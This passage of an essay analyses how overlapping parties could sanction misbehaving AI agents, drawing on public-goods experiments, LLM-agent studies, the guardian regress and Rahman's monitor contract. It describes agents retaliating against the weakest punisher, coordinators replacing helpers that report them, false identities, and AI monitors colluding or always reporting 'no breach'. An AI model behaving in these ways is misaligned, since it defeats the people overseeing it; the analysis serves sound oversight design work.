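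The validators may also have been less independent than their number suggests. The Foundation maintained that neither it nor Mysten Labs could control them. Critics quoted by Blockworks replied that running a validator required a deposit of 30 million SUI, so the Foundation's economic weight could make its suggestions hard to refuse. The 90.9% vote could mean that nearly all the validators judged the theft for themselves and agreed, or that many followed the Foundation's lead. Excluding the Foundation's stake from the count doesn't show which happened.

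Some developers objected to the freeze even though the theft was clear, because the validators could use the same method against an account that had stolen nothing. Others feared that governments would now demand such freezes. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* draws a comparison with Ethereum, another blockchain, whose community split in 2016 over reversing a theft. Those who rejected the reversal kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic. Users who distrust Sui's validators can likewise move to another blockchain. Companies that depend on AI agents would have less choice if the main cloud providers agreed on which agents to shut down. A provider with its own agents could also press the others to shut down a competitor's.

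## Who pays to punish when everyone may punish

Sui's validators froze the stolen funds by editing a configuration file, which took each of them very little effort. Punishing an offender is usually a greater burden. A company that reports an AI agent may lose a supplier, spend weeks collecting evidence or become the agent's next target. Everyone who deals with the agent benefits from the sanction, whoever imposes it, so each would rather leave the punishing to others. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. In first-order free-riding, people enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it. Overlapping enforcement works only if someone solves the second-order problem, because a right to punish that no one uses doesn't deter offenders.

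### Ten parties and one rule-breaker

Suppose ten companies trade with an agent that breaks a rule. If any company punishes the agent, the agent behaves better and each company gains 3, but punishing costs the punisher 10. Together they gain 30 for a cost of 10, so the group comes out 20 ahead. But the company that punishes ends up 7 worse off, while the other nine gain 3 each without paying. So each company waits for another to punish the agent, and all ten miss the gain.

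If the cost falls to 2, any company would rather punish the agent than let it get away with the breach, but would still prefer another company to do it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. When the companies can't agree on whose turn it is, each may punish only some of the time. Let c be the cost of punishing, b the gain to each company, n the number of companies and w the chance that a company waits. A company is indifferent between punishing and waiting when the gain it would lose if the others all waited, b × w^(n−1), equals c. The chance that all n companies wait is then

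$$P_{\text{none}} = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

as long as c is less than b.

| Cost of punishing | Chance that nobody punishes, ten companies | Chance that nobody punishes, two companies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 64% | 44% |
| 1 | 30% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.1% |

Punishment is more likely with two companies than with ten, because each has fewer others to count on to act. Giving more parties the right to punish can therefore make punishment less likely, unless punishing takes very little effort or resources or the parties agree on who goes first.

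### Punishing those who don't punish

The companies could also penalise any member of the group that ignores a breach. But imposing that penalty also burdens whoever does it, while everyone benefits from a more vigilant group. A company that punishes rule-breakers but not the companies that ignore them is free-riding one level up. Penalising that company creates the same problem at a third level.

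Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued in 2001 that once most parties punish, each level of punishment costs less than the one below it. In the example, suppose a breach occurs in 5% of rounds, and in 5% of those cases someone who should punish it fails to. A company that never punishes breaches saves 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a round. One that punishes breaches but not failures to punish them saves only 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.025 a round. At the third level, the saving is about 0.001. A slight loss of reputation, or a habit of doing what most others do, would outweigh such a small saving.

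But if 90% of breaches lead to a lapse, the savings at the three levels are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.41, so they hardly shrink. Henrich and Boyd's argument can explain why a group that already punishes keeps doing so, but a group in which nobody punishes needs some other way to start. An agent that can cause many lapses at once, perhaps by fooling a monitor that several companies use, could also push a vigilant group back towards not punishing.

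### Strangers who punish and offenders who hit back

People punish more readily than the ten-company example predicts. In a 2002 experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, players in groups of four each received 20 units of money and could put any amount into a common pool, which the experimenters enlarged and shared equally. The groups changed after every round, so a player who punished someone would not benefit if that person later behaved better. Under one set of rules, a player could give up one unit to take three from another member. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, shows that contributions rose from round to round when players could punish and fell when they could not. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free-riders, a motive that AI agents may not have.

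Players in that experiment couldn't retaliate. In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let players pay to punish whoever had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperative players became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish at all.

People may fear retaliation most when punishment matters most. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) describes a field experiment with people going about their ordinary lives. These people did not punish serious violations more than minor ones, either by confronting the violator or by withholding help, but they worried more about retaliation when the violation was serious. Deterrence requires stronger punishment for more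 serious violations, because they often bring the offender a larger gain.

Groups can avoid waiting for one another to punish by leaving it to their strongest member. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) found that players did this without discussing it, even when the strongest member lost money by punishing. Among companies that deal with AI agents, the strongest would probably be a large cloud or payment provider. It could withstand retaliation better than a small customer, but the other companies would then depend on an enforcer that nobody had chosen.

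### Withholding help from those in bad standing

People can punish an offender without losing anything themselves by refusing to help. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd modeled this in *Indirect Reciprocity Can Stabilize Cooperation Without the Second-Order Free Rider Problem* (2004). Members of a group first choose whether to contribute to a joint project, and then have many chances to help one another. Those who didn't contribute lose their good standing, and the others stop helping them. If the helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 4, a member who is refused help twenty times misses out on 80, while each person who refuses saves 1. Refusing doesn't harm the refuser's standing either, so nobody gains by leaving the punishment to others.

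*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) extends this kind of theory to groups. In every stable arrangement that sustained cooperation, people helped only when everyone in the group had a good reputation. This deters free-riders but also hurts the honest people grouped with them. A population can get stuck refusing to help, so the paper suggests giving people with bad reputations a reasonable chance to recover.

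Withholding help works less well in markets. Trade usually benefits both sides, so a company that refuses to deal with a good supplier gives up income instead of saving the cost of helping. If each of the ten companies earns 5 by dealing with the offending agent, refusing costs it 5, which is more than the 3 it would gain from the agent's better behaviour. The agent can also offer a discount to anyone who keeps trading with it.

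The parties must also agree on who is in bad standing. Otherwise, a company that refuses to deal with an offender can look like an offender and lose its own standing. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) notes that strangers who meet only once need a shared reputation system, which depends on either a central assessor or members monitoring one another. Checking reputations takes work, so the second-order problem can return even when a company loses nothing by refusing to deal with an offender.

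### Punishing only when enough others will join

A punisher can also wait for others before acting. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles modelled punishers who first signal their willingness and then act only if enough others have signalled too. The burden on each punisher falls as more join in. A punisher with too few allies bears only the burden of signalling, so the practice can spread even when punishers are rare.

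If the companies that join split the cost of 10 equally, the threshold determines whether joining pays.

| Companies needed | Cost to each | Net gain to each punisher |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With a threshold of four, a company that knows it is the fourth will join. But the six companies that stay out gain 3 each, so every company would rather be one of them. A threshold of ten removes that temptation, because the punishment fails if any company stays out. But it also lets an offender block the punishment by winning over one company, which is the usual trade-off in choosing how many enforcers must agree. And if a company signals that it will pay and then doesn't, the others have to decide whether to punish it.

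The review *Punishment* cites several experiments in which punishment promoted cooperation better when the group decided on it by consensus. This may be partly because people accept a group's decision more readily than a single rival's.

### Paying for a common punisher

Parties can also pay in advance for someone to punish on their behalf. Toshio Yamagishi tested this in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986). Members of four-person groups could contribute to a joint project and, separately, to a fund that penalised whoever had contributed least. Without the fund, people who generally distrusted others gave less to the project than more trusting people did. When there was a fund, they gave more to it, apparently because they wanted assurance that the others would contribute to the project too.

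*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compared such a fund with individual punishment. One hundred people played in groups of five. In each round, a player could stay out for a guaranteed €0.40, or join in and choose whether to contribute €0.50 to a pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 3.1 and divided it among those who joined, so each made a net €1.05 if all five contributed.

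With individual punishment, players saw the contributions first and could then pay €0.50 to fine a non-contributor €1. With the fund, or "police", players chose whether to pay a €0.50 tax before anyone contributed. Each taxpayer then added €1 to the fine on every non-contributor. Eight of the twenty groups had both methods available in the final game. After the tenth round of that game, both methods also penalised players who contributed but did not support punishment.

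That change made the fund dominant. In the last ten rounds, most players in a group paid the tax 87.5% of the time, and individual punishment almost disappeared. The fund was so stable because a player who stopped paying the tax while the other four paid it saved €0.50 but faced a fine of €4.

However, players paid the tax even when there was nobody to punish. In groups that had only the fund, the average payoff with fines for non-payers was about €0.51 a round, not much more than players could get by staying out. The best average in the experiment was €0.79. Traulsen and colleagues made the fund expensive to see whether players would choose a stable system over an efficient one.

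*Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) introduced a cheaper fund and tested it on 125 students, again in groups of five. Each taxpayer paid €0.05 plus an equal share of a fixed cost. When the fund also fined non-payers, the fixed cost was €0.50, so five taxpayers paid €0.15 each. One taxpayer was enough to set up the fund.

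When the fund didn't fine non-payers, paying the tax was a volunteer's dilemma. Hilbe and colleagues calculated that self-interested players would each pay about a quarter of the time, so nobody would pay in roughly 23% of rounds. In the experiment, adding fines for non-payers raised the share of players contributing to the pool from 61.4% to 96.5%, and the average payoff from €0.63 to €0.86.

The students then chose which kind of fund to use. In ten groups, players could switch every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. In the other fifteen groups, a single majority vote bound everyone for the remaining fifteen rounds.

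| | Free to switch | Binding majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that first chose fines for non-payers | 2 of 10 | 12 of 15 |
| Choices made or rounds played under such fines | 35.6% | 80.0% |
| Average payoff per round | €0.64 | €0.86 |

Players who could switch learned to support fining non-payers, with support rising from 19.6% in the first five rounds to 54.8% in the last five, but by then they had lost money. This suggests that a voluntary enforcement fund for AI agents could start badly, because companies could choose a cloud provider that doesn't charge for it. A law that binds all providers would be closer to the majority vote.

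A fund of this kind also handles the higher levels of punishment, so nobody needs a separate reason to punish those who fail to punish. Hilbe and colleagues point out that players pay the tax in advance, which makes non-payers easy to spot, and that one body can fine both rule-breakers and non-payers. When the fund can't afford to punish everyone, cooperation takes hold if it fines non-payers before rule-breakers, according to *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*. A fund that fines rule-breakers first may run out of money as its supporters stop paying.

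Starting such a fund can be difficult in a large population. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) models a reward for cooperation, with an extra reward for supporting the fund. In the model, these rewards moved a population of free-riders towards paying for punishment, then died out. A government could similarly subsidise the first companies to share monitoring costs, although the model doesn't show how large the subsidy should be.

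A common fund with compulsory payments is the best supported of these solutions, but it brings back a central enforcer. In both fund experiments, the rules fixed the fines and the players could not bribe or attack the fund. In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016), followers funded a leader who could use the money to punish any of them. A leader with that freedom can protect the system by punishing followers who don't pay, but can also use the threat of punishment to demand more money than enforcement requires.

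### Language models as punishers

Several recent experiments have let language models choose whether to join a group whose members can pay to sanction one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents received 20 tokens a round, chose between such a group and one without sanctions, and then decided how much to put into a common pool. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports the contribution rates as 69–94% for traditional models and 27–63% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding. Those models are old by 2026 standards, but the result is a reason not to assume that better reasoning makes agents more willing to support shared enforcement.

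*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reran a human experiment with language models of several sizes. The agents could pay to punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. Punishment had sustained cooperation among people but didn't increase it among the agents at any model size. The agents didn't seem to retaliate either. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. This is reassuring for punishers, but an agent in a short game played for tokens has much less reason to retaliate than one whose long-running project is under threat.

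Agents also seem reluctant to invent individual punishment. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had groups of agents discuss what rules they should live by, in ten runs of each of three environments. In one environment, an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another. None of the 30 discussions produced a rule telling agents to punish one another at their own expense. The agents proposed penalties, but only ones that an overseer or the simulation itself would impose. When the researchers instead used an evolutionary search to find rules, it produced individual punishment.

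Agents do punish when instructed to. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), researchers assigned strategies to agents, including one that punishes both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish. The agents identified the right targets very reliably. But when the model set the size of the penalties, rule-breakers had taken over the population by the second iteration. The researchers also tried fixed penalties of three and six times what the punisher lost by punishing. With heavy enough penalties, every agent ended up with the strategy of punishing both groups.

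An enforcer therefore shouldn't rely on agents to start punishing one another or to set suitable penalties. It may be able to rely on them to follow a published scale of penalties if their operators tell them to. But the operators then face the free-rider problem, because each would rather instruct its own agents to ignore breaches and leave the punishing to other companies' agents.

### Narrowing an agent's standing

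A contract can oblige operators to take part in punishment. In November 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposed that trading partners narrow an offender's standing, and that an agent's instructions include a duty to report any breach it observes in its dealings with others. A supplier might then refuse the offender's large orders but still accept small ones. Software at each company would check every action against the agreed terms, so nobody would have to decide each time whether punishing is worth the trouble.

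The proposal takes the idea from Colin Turnbull's account of the BaMbuti, hunters in the Ituri forest of central Africa who had no chiefs or courts. A hunter called Cephu set his net in front of everyone else's to catch game first. The others took back the meat and shunned him for several hours, and a youth of little standing refused him a chair. Cephu was singing with the band again that night. Critics accuse Turnbull of idealising the BaMbuti, but the punishment he describes took little effort from each person, could be carried out by even the weakest, and ended quickly.

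The band had advantages that companies dealing with AI agents may lack. Everyone knew what Cephu had done, he couldn't return as someone else, and he needed the others to hunt. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register to tie each agent to a legal person, but leaves open whether disapproval or narrower standing would change an agent's conduct. It suggests testing this in simulations and measuring how often agents make false reports or collude in them.

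A duty to report doesn't completely solve the free-rider problem, because failures to report are hard to detect. A company whose agent ignores a partner's breach can claim that the agent never noticed it. Someone has to search the records to disprove this, and everyone else benefits without sharing the work.

### When punishing is nearly free

Software can make imposing a penalty very cheap. In the ten-company example, when punishing costs 0.1 instead of 10, the chance that nobody punishes falls from 100% to 2%. Companies could reduce the cost further by agreeing on the penalty beforehand. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests that the parties to an agreement record who is responsible for each kind of failure and what happens if it occurs. For instance, if payment instructions don't match a service's statements, the injured party could get a refund from money already set aside. The refund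 gives that party a good reason to make a claim, but people outside the agreement may suffer from the same failure and have no claim on the money.

Making penalties easier to apply doesn't reduce the work of gathering evidence. If it takes 10 units of work to verify a breach and 0.1 to apply the penalty, whoever does both still loses 7.1. The companies could share the cost of a common investigator, but they would again have to choose between voluntary and compulsory payment.

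Wrongful penalties also become easier to impose. If each of the ten companies has a 2% chance of reporting an honest agent by mistake, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. If one report is enough to trigger the full sanction, then in the earlier case, where p × q was 0.4 and S was 300, breaking the rule would raise the agent's expected loss by only about 65, which is too little to deter a breach worth 100. A small deposit, which an accuser loses if a report turns out to be malicious, would discourage competitors from making false reports, but it would also make honest reports more expensive.

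### When an offender can start again under a new name

Losing its standing affects an agent only while it keeps the same identity. If a new account costs 20 and gives the agent the same access as before, a sanction meant to cost it 300 costs it at most 20. With p × q at 0.4, its expected loss is at most 8, against a gain of 100. A new identity would have to cost at least 250 to deter the agent.

Companies could demand a deposit of that size or give new agents very little access until they have built up a record. Either policy would burden honest newcomers. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick described this burden in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) and argued that distrust of newcomers is hard to avoid when people can change names freely.

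The register in *Law at the Speed of AI* is meant to avoid much of this burden. It would reject agents with unclear ownership. If an agent started a helper agent, the person responsible for the first agent would also be responsible for the helper's acts, even after the helper was gone. New copies of an agent would need their own entries under the original. An operator could still recruit other people to register agents on its behalf, and the register would not constrain agents whose trading partners don't require registration.

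An operator could also use false identities to manipulate punishment. With a hundred accounts, it could praise its own agent, accuse a rival's, or make it appear that enough parties had agreed to punish. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a report that found no reputation system in use that both resists false identities and avoids giving too much weight to praise.

### When an offender can retaliate against the weakest

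Sharing the work of punishing can protect punishers from retaliation. Suppose each company loses only 1 by punishing, and the offending agent can retaliate once, causing one company to lose 15. A company that punishes alone gains 3 and loses 16. If at least eight companies punish and the agent picks one of them at random, each one's expected loss from retaliation is at most 15/8. With the 1 lost by punishing, its total expected loss is at most 2.875, slightly less than the 3 it gains.

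But the agent can choose its target. It could publish a numbered list of the ten companies and threaten to attack the first one on the list that joins. The company at the top would be certain to be attacked if it joined, so it stays out. The second company would then be the target if it joined, so it stays out too, and the same reasoning applies down the list. If the companies believe the threat, the agent can deter all ten even if it can attack only one.

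A coordinator, an agent that starts and directs other agents, has even more power over the helpers that might report it. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a scenario in which a helper refuses its coordinator's request or records disapproval, much as the youth refused Cephu a chair. But a coordinator that can end a helper's run can replace it with a more compliant one. Helpers' reports would need to reach someone outside the coordinator's control before the coordinator could respond.

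Companies can defeat the numbered list by keeping their decisions secret until enough have joined, then suspending the agent's access everywhere at once. The agent doesn't know whom to threaten beforehand and has less power to retaliate afterwards. Someone still has to collect the secret decisions, confirm that they come from real companies and give the signal to act. If the agent's operator appeals, the operator will need to see the evidence, which may reveal who supplied it.

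## Whether every chain of enforcers ends in one that nobody enforces

Companies that keep their decisions secret until enough have joined need someone to count those decisions honestly. Another body could check the counter, but then someone has to check that body. The guardian regress is the argument that each enforcer needs a further enforcer to keep it honest, without end. Since there are only so many enforcers, the chain seems to end with one that nobody can sanction.

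### The argument and its history

The argument runs as follows:

1. A rule binds people only if an enforcer can punish them for breaking it.
2. Only rules keep enforcers honest.
3. So each enforcer needs another enforcer.
4. The number of enforcers is finite, so every chain of them ends.
5. So the enforcer at the end of the chain is unenforced.

The conclusion follows only if "another enforcer" means someone who isn't already in the chain. If each of ten enforcers answers to one of the other nine, the chain never ends, although there are only ten of them.

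In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that the guardians of the ideal city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz contrasts this optimism with the question the Roman poet Juvenal asked about five centuries later, of who would guard the guards themselves. Juvenal was writing about husbands who lock up their wives and post guards at the door. The wife in the poem plans ahead and starts with the guards, so the passage is an early description of capture.

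Thomas Hobbes used the regress to argue for absolute power. Chapter 29 of his *Leviathan* (1651) counts the belief that a sovereign is subject to the civil laws among the doctrines that weaken or destroy a state. Hobbes reasoned that putting the laws above the sovereign also puts above him a judge who can punish him, which makes that judge a new sovereign. The new sovereign would need "a third, to punish the second", and so on without end. Hobbes therefore stopped the chain at the first sovereign, who makes the laws and isn't bound by them.

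But many governments lose cases in their own courts and obey the ruling, even though the judges don't command the army. Hobbes assumed that anyone who can punish a ruler must rank above the ruler in everything. A court that can strike down a law but depends on parliament for its budget is above parliament in one respect and below it in another. *Sovereignty as Exchange of Political Property Rights* defines a sovereign without this ranking, as a party to political bargains that no third party enforces. These bargains can still hold if each side would lose by breaking them.

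### Devices and people of conviction

One way to end the chain is to use a device that enforces a rule without a guard. Hurwicz mentions spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, and tribes that left offenders on an island too far from shore to swim. A time lock on a bank vault works similarly. Robbers gain nothing by threatening the manager, who can't open the vault before morning either. Such devices break the regress at its third step, because a lock has no interests and so nobody has to police it.

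However, people design the device, maintain it and decide when to replace it. On the Sui blockchain, software enforced the rule that only an account's owner could spend its money, until the validators agreed to install an exception. They had a good reason, but the software could enforce the rule only as long as they didn't change it. A device prevents people from changing certain decisions, such as when the vault opens tonight, but someone still chooses tomorrow's opening time.

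Some people enforce rules because they believe in them. Hurwicz calls such a person an "intervenor", someone whose ethics rule out corruption and who has enough power or standing to discourage it in others. On this view, rules are not the only thing that keeps enforcers honest, which is close to what Glaucon had in mind. Hurwicz thought intervenors existed but were rare, and gave the example of judges who honestly apply the constitution as they understand it.

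Conviction fails when too few enforcers share it. Hurwicz gives Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, as his example of a rule that its society couldn't implement. Many officials and much of the public didn't believe in the ban, and bribery was common. Even where conviction works, it is hard to base a plan on. The economist Roger Myerson warns in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* that almost any institution would perform well if everyone in it were benevolent, so a designer learns very little by assuming benevolence. An outsider also can't easily distinguish an honest judge from one who hasn't yet been offered a large enough bribe.

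Hurwicz's case relied on ambition as well as on intervenors, who act from conviction. In the agency where staff shared their bribes with their supervisors, higher judicial officials eventually set up a sting operation that led to arrests. The officials weren't elected, but the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Ambition would have discouraged them from acting if the people who decided promotions had also been taking a share of the bribes.

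### Circles of guards

Voters can remove a corrupt supervisor, and Hurwicz points out that the police whom the supervisor oversees also protect the voters, so the chain comes back to where it started. In his simplest version, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. A finite number of guards is enough to give every guard an enforcer, because an enforcer can be someone already in the chain.

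A circle can keep its members honest, but it can also keep them corrupt. Suppose that a guard can take a bribe of 10. An honest watcher would report it, and the guard would lose 30, ending up 20 worse off. A corrupt watcher would keep quiet in return for half, leaving the guard 5 better off. If h is the chance that the watcher is honest, taking the bribe pays on average

$$5(1-h) - 20h = 5 - 25h$$

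A guard therefore stays honest if h is at least 0.2. With the same treasure, bribe and penalty, bribes are worth taking if all three guards expect corruption, but not if they all expect honesty.

A single failure can also spread. If guard 1 becomes corrupt and guard 2 is slow to act, guard 3 finds that nobody honest is watching and can start taking bribes. Guard 2 can then do the same, which leaves nobody to report guard 1. The circle survives only if guard 2 responds before the other two have changed their behaviour. Three AI monitors that check one another in a circle would need the same time to respond, and wouldn't have it if they all ran on the same model and shared its flaw.

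### When failing to punish is itself punished

Parties who deal with each other repeatedly can do without a fixed circle of enforcers. If an enforcer lets a breach pass, the others later stop cooperating with that enforcer and with anyone who continues to do so. Like the circle, this arrangement needs no top enforcer, because the parties take turns enforcing.

Suppose that punishing a breach costs an enforcer 10, and that good standing is worth 2 in each later round. If the chance of a further round is always δ, an enforcer who neglects a breach saves 10 now and loses on average

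$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

That comes to 18 when δ is 0.9, so the enforcer punishes, but only 8 when δ is 0.8, so it doesn't. Repetition therefore fails when the parties don't expect to keep meeting for long. A temporary copy of an agent has little to lose after its current job, like the agents near the end of their budgets in the Hugging Face incident.

The threat can also fail between parties who expect to deal with each other for years. Once an enforcer has let a breach pass, refusing to work with it may hurt everyone, so the others have reason to forgive it. An enforcer that expects to be forgiven has less reason to punish the breach. Punishment experiments suggest that a fund with compulsory payments is more reliable, but then someone has to oversee whoever runs the fund.

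### Rulers who need other people

The philosopher David Hume, in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, looked to the people under the ruler, rather than for someone above the ruler as Hobbes had. He was surprised at how easily the few govern the many, since the governed always have force on their side. He concluded that "it is therefore, on opinion only that government is founded". By opinion he meant people's belief that the government serves the general interest, has a right to rule and protects their property.

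Hume applied this to despots as well. A Roman emperor could drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". A tyrant can't rely on fear alone, because one man can physically overpower only a few people. People fear him because they expect others to obey him. On this view, even the ruler at the top of the chain has an enforcer, the people whose obedience gives him his power.

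Those people can restrain a ruler only if they act together. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ. In his example, a ruler can take 3 units from either of two groups, A and B. A group that resists loses 1 unit, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist.

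If the ruler takes from A alone, B gains nothing right away by resisting, and the ruler can secure B's support by giving it part of what he took. A expects that resisting alone would fail and raise its loss from 3 to 4, so it gives in too. But the ruler may take from B next. If each group expects the other's help only as long as it gives its own, then losing 1 now by helping A resist protects B from losing 3 later. A ruler who knows that both groups will resist doesn't take from either, so neither has to resist.

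Both outcomes can last. The better one requires the groups to agree beforehand on what counts as an abuse, because a group that thinks the ruler acted properly won't resist. Weingast applies the theory to England's Glorious Revolution. James II and his predecessor had moved against the Whigs with help from the Tories. When James threatened the Tories' interests too, leaders of both parties turned against him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed the royal acts that both parties regarded as illegal, which made the next abuse easier to recognise. Weingast calls limits on a ruler self-enforcing when it is in the ruler's interest to respect them.

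### What the regress proves

The regress argument shows only that every finite system of enforcement contains either an enforcer nobody can sanction or a circle of enforcers. If we start with one of ten enforcers and keep moving to someone who can sanction the current one, then by the tenth step we must either reach someone nobody can sanction or return to someone we have already passed. Hobbes was wrong to rule out the circle, but a circle won't necessarily keep anyone honest.

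Myerson explains the remaining gap with a puzzle from the economist Kaushik Basu. A visitor to a city takes a taxi and owes $20 when she gets out. Why does she pay, if nobody else is on the street and she'll never see the driver again? He might threaten to fight her for the money, but he could make the same threat to a pedestrian who never took a ride.

In Myerson's version, the $20 lies on the ground between them, and each can claim it or walk away. If only one claims it, that person gets the $20. If both claim it, they struggle and both lose. Whoever expects the other to insist does best to leave, so there is one Nash equilibrium in which she gets the money and another in which he does. In a third equilibrium, each gives up at a random time. If struggling costs each of them $1 a minute, this struggle lasts almost ten minutes on average and uses up everything they could expect to win.

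The pedestrian faces the same payoffs as the passenger, so money and threats can't explain why only the passenger pays. The difference is that both people on the street know who owes what, and each expects the other to act on it. Adding a police officer doesn't remove the problem, because we would still have to explain why the officer would arrest the passenger for not paying but not the pedestrian. The officer's reasons depend on what colleagues and superiors expect, and their reasons depend on what others expect.

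Something other than enforcement therefore determines which equilibrium people reach. In another of Myerson's examples, people sitting in a circle each write down one name. If all the names match, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200. Before they write, a stranger puts a crown on one player's head. The crown changes no payoff, but everyone may write that player's name because each expects the others to. The crown can have this effect only because agreeing on a name is already an equilibrium. If each player were instead paid $100 for each person who wrote their name, all of them would write their own names and ignore the crown.

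Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, develop a similar account of law. Ordinary people impose most of the punishment, by refusing to cooperate or by damaging an offender's reputation. To do so, they need a shared classification of what deserves punishment and an institution that announces it. The model predicts that this works only if the institution's rules are stable, open, clear and general. Hadfield and Weingast admit that they can't yet say how to build such an order where none exists. This is a serious gap for AI agents, because companies that deploy agents from many developers would be starting without a shared history or agreement on what counts as a breach.

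Groups of AI monitors face the same problem on a small scale. Myerson describes three people who are each asked whether a picture shows Abraham Lincoln and get $100 if their answer matches at least one other player's. They may all answer truthfully, but they would earn just as much by always answering "No". If developers reward three monitors for agreeing with one another, the monitors may always report "no breach", which is usually correct anyway. To prevent that, someone has to know the right answer in at least some cases.

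### Rahman's contract for the monitor

David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) shows how to use known answers to keep a monitor honest without hiring a second one. His 2010 working paper of the same title begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and employs Bob to check the till against the bills each night. Ann can't see whether he does it. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he'll report one without looking. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to check.

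Ann solves this by taking money from the till on some nights without telling Bob. On those nights, she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

The full model has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Working and monitoring each take effort equivalent to 1 unit of pay. Robinson sees whether Friday worked only if he monitors. The owner secretly asks Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk the rest of the time. Separately, he asks Robinson to monitor with probability σ, and he pays them only when he has asked Robinson to monitor. Friday receives 1/σ if the owner asked him to work and Robinson reports that he did. Robinson receives 1/μ for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking.

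Suppose that μ is 0.9. These are Robinson's choices when the owner asks him to monitor:

| What Robinson does | Pay if Friday was asked to work (90%) | Pay if Friday was asked to shirk (10%) | Average pay | Effort saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and reports the truth | 1.11 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rests and reports work | 1.11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rests and reports shirking | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

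Robinson is indifferent between monitoring and resting, and slightly higher payments would make him prefer monitoring. Friday is also just willing to work when asked, because his average pay of 1 covers his effort. If the owner always asked Friday to work, Robinson could rest and report every time that Friday had worked, and Friday would then shirk. The owner must therefore occasionally ask Friday to shirk, and loses some work by doing so.

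The owner wants Friday to work nearly always and Robinson to monitor rarely. Rahman's contract can get as close to this as the owner likes, which Rahman calls virtual enforcement, but the payments grow without limit as it gets closer. When Friday is asked to work 99% of the time (μ = 0.99), a correct report of shirking has to earn Robinson 100. If the owner can't pay more than M, he must ask Friday to shirk at least 1/M of the time, which is 5% for a maximum payment of 20.

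Rahman also works out when such contracts are possible. For a contract to work whatever the parties prefer, every way for the worker to disobey must change what the monitor is likely to report, at least when the monitor checks. The monitor's own shortcuts don't all have to be detectable. Payments can discourage a shortcut that changes the reports, and one that never changes them, whatever anyone else does, catches the worker just as well as proper monitoring. For example, Bob might weigh the coins instead of counting them, and Ann can let him. He might then cheat on the weighing, but the same reasoning applies again. Because he has a finite number of possible actions, this eventually leads to a way of checking that he can't profitably abandon without being detected, so no second monitor is needed.

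When the parties' preferences are known, some undetectable disobedience is harmless because nobody gains from it. But the owner must still be able to deter every profitable breach with payments below some common limit, and the monitor must be willing to do the checking this requires. In one of Rahman's examples, Friday can also play solitaire, which looks exactly like work to Robinson. Friday never does worse by playing than by working, and sometimes does better, so no payment based on Robinson's reports will get him to work.

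Another weakness of the contract is that Friday can tell Robinson what instructions he received from the owner, and then neither has to make an effort. Rahman describes payments that remove Friday's reason to tell, but they can't stop Robinson from buying the information. The owner can prevent that too if there is a second worker.

Robinson and Friday also have to trust the owner to pay as promised. Rahman describes a version with two workers in which the payments among the three employees add up to zero. The owner then has no money at stake and no reason to lie about who was right, so Rahman concludes that nobody needs to monitor the owner. But a dishonest owner could still sell Robinson the list of days on which Friday was secretly told to shirk.

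### Planted violations for AI overseers

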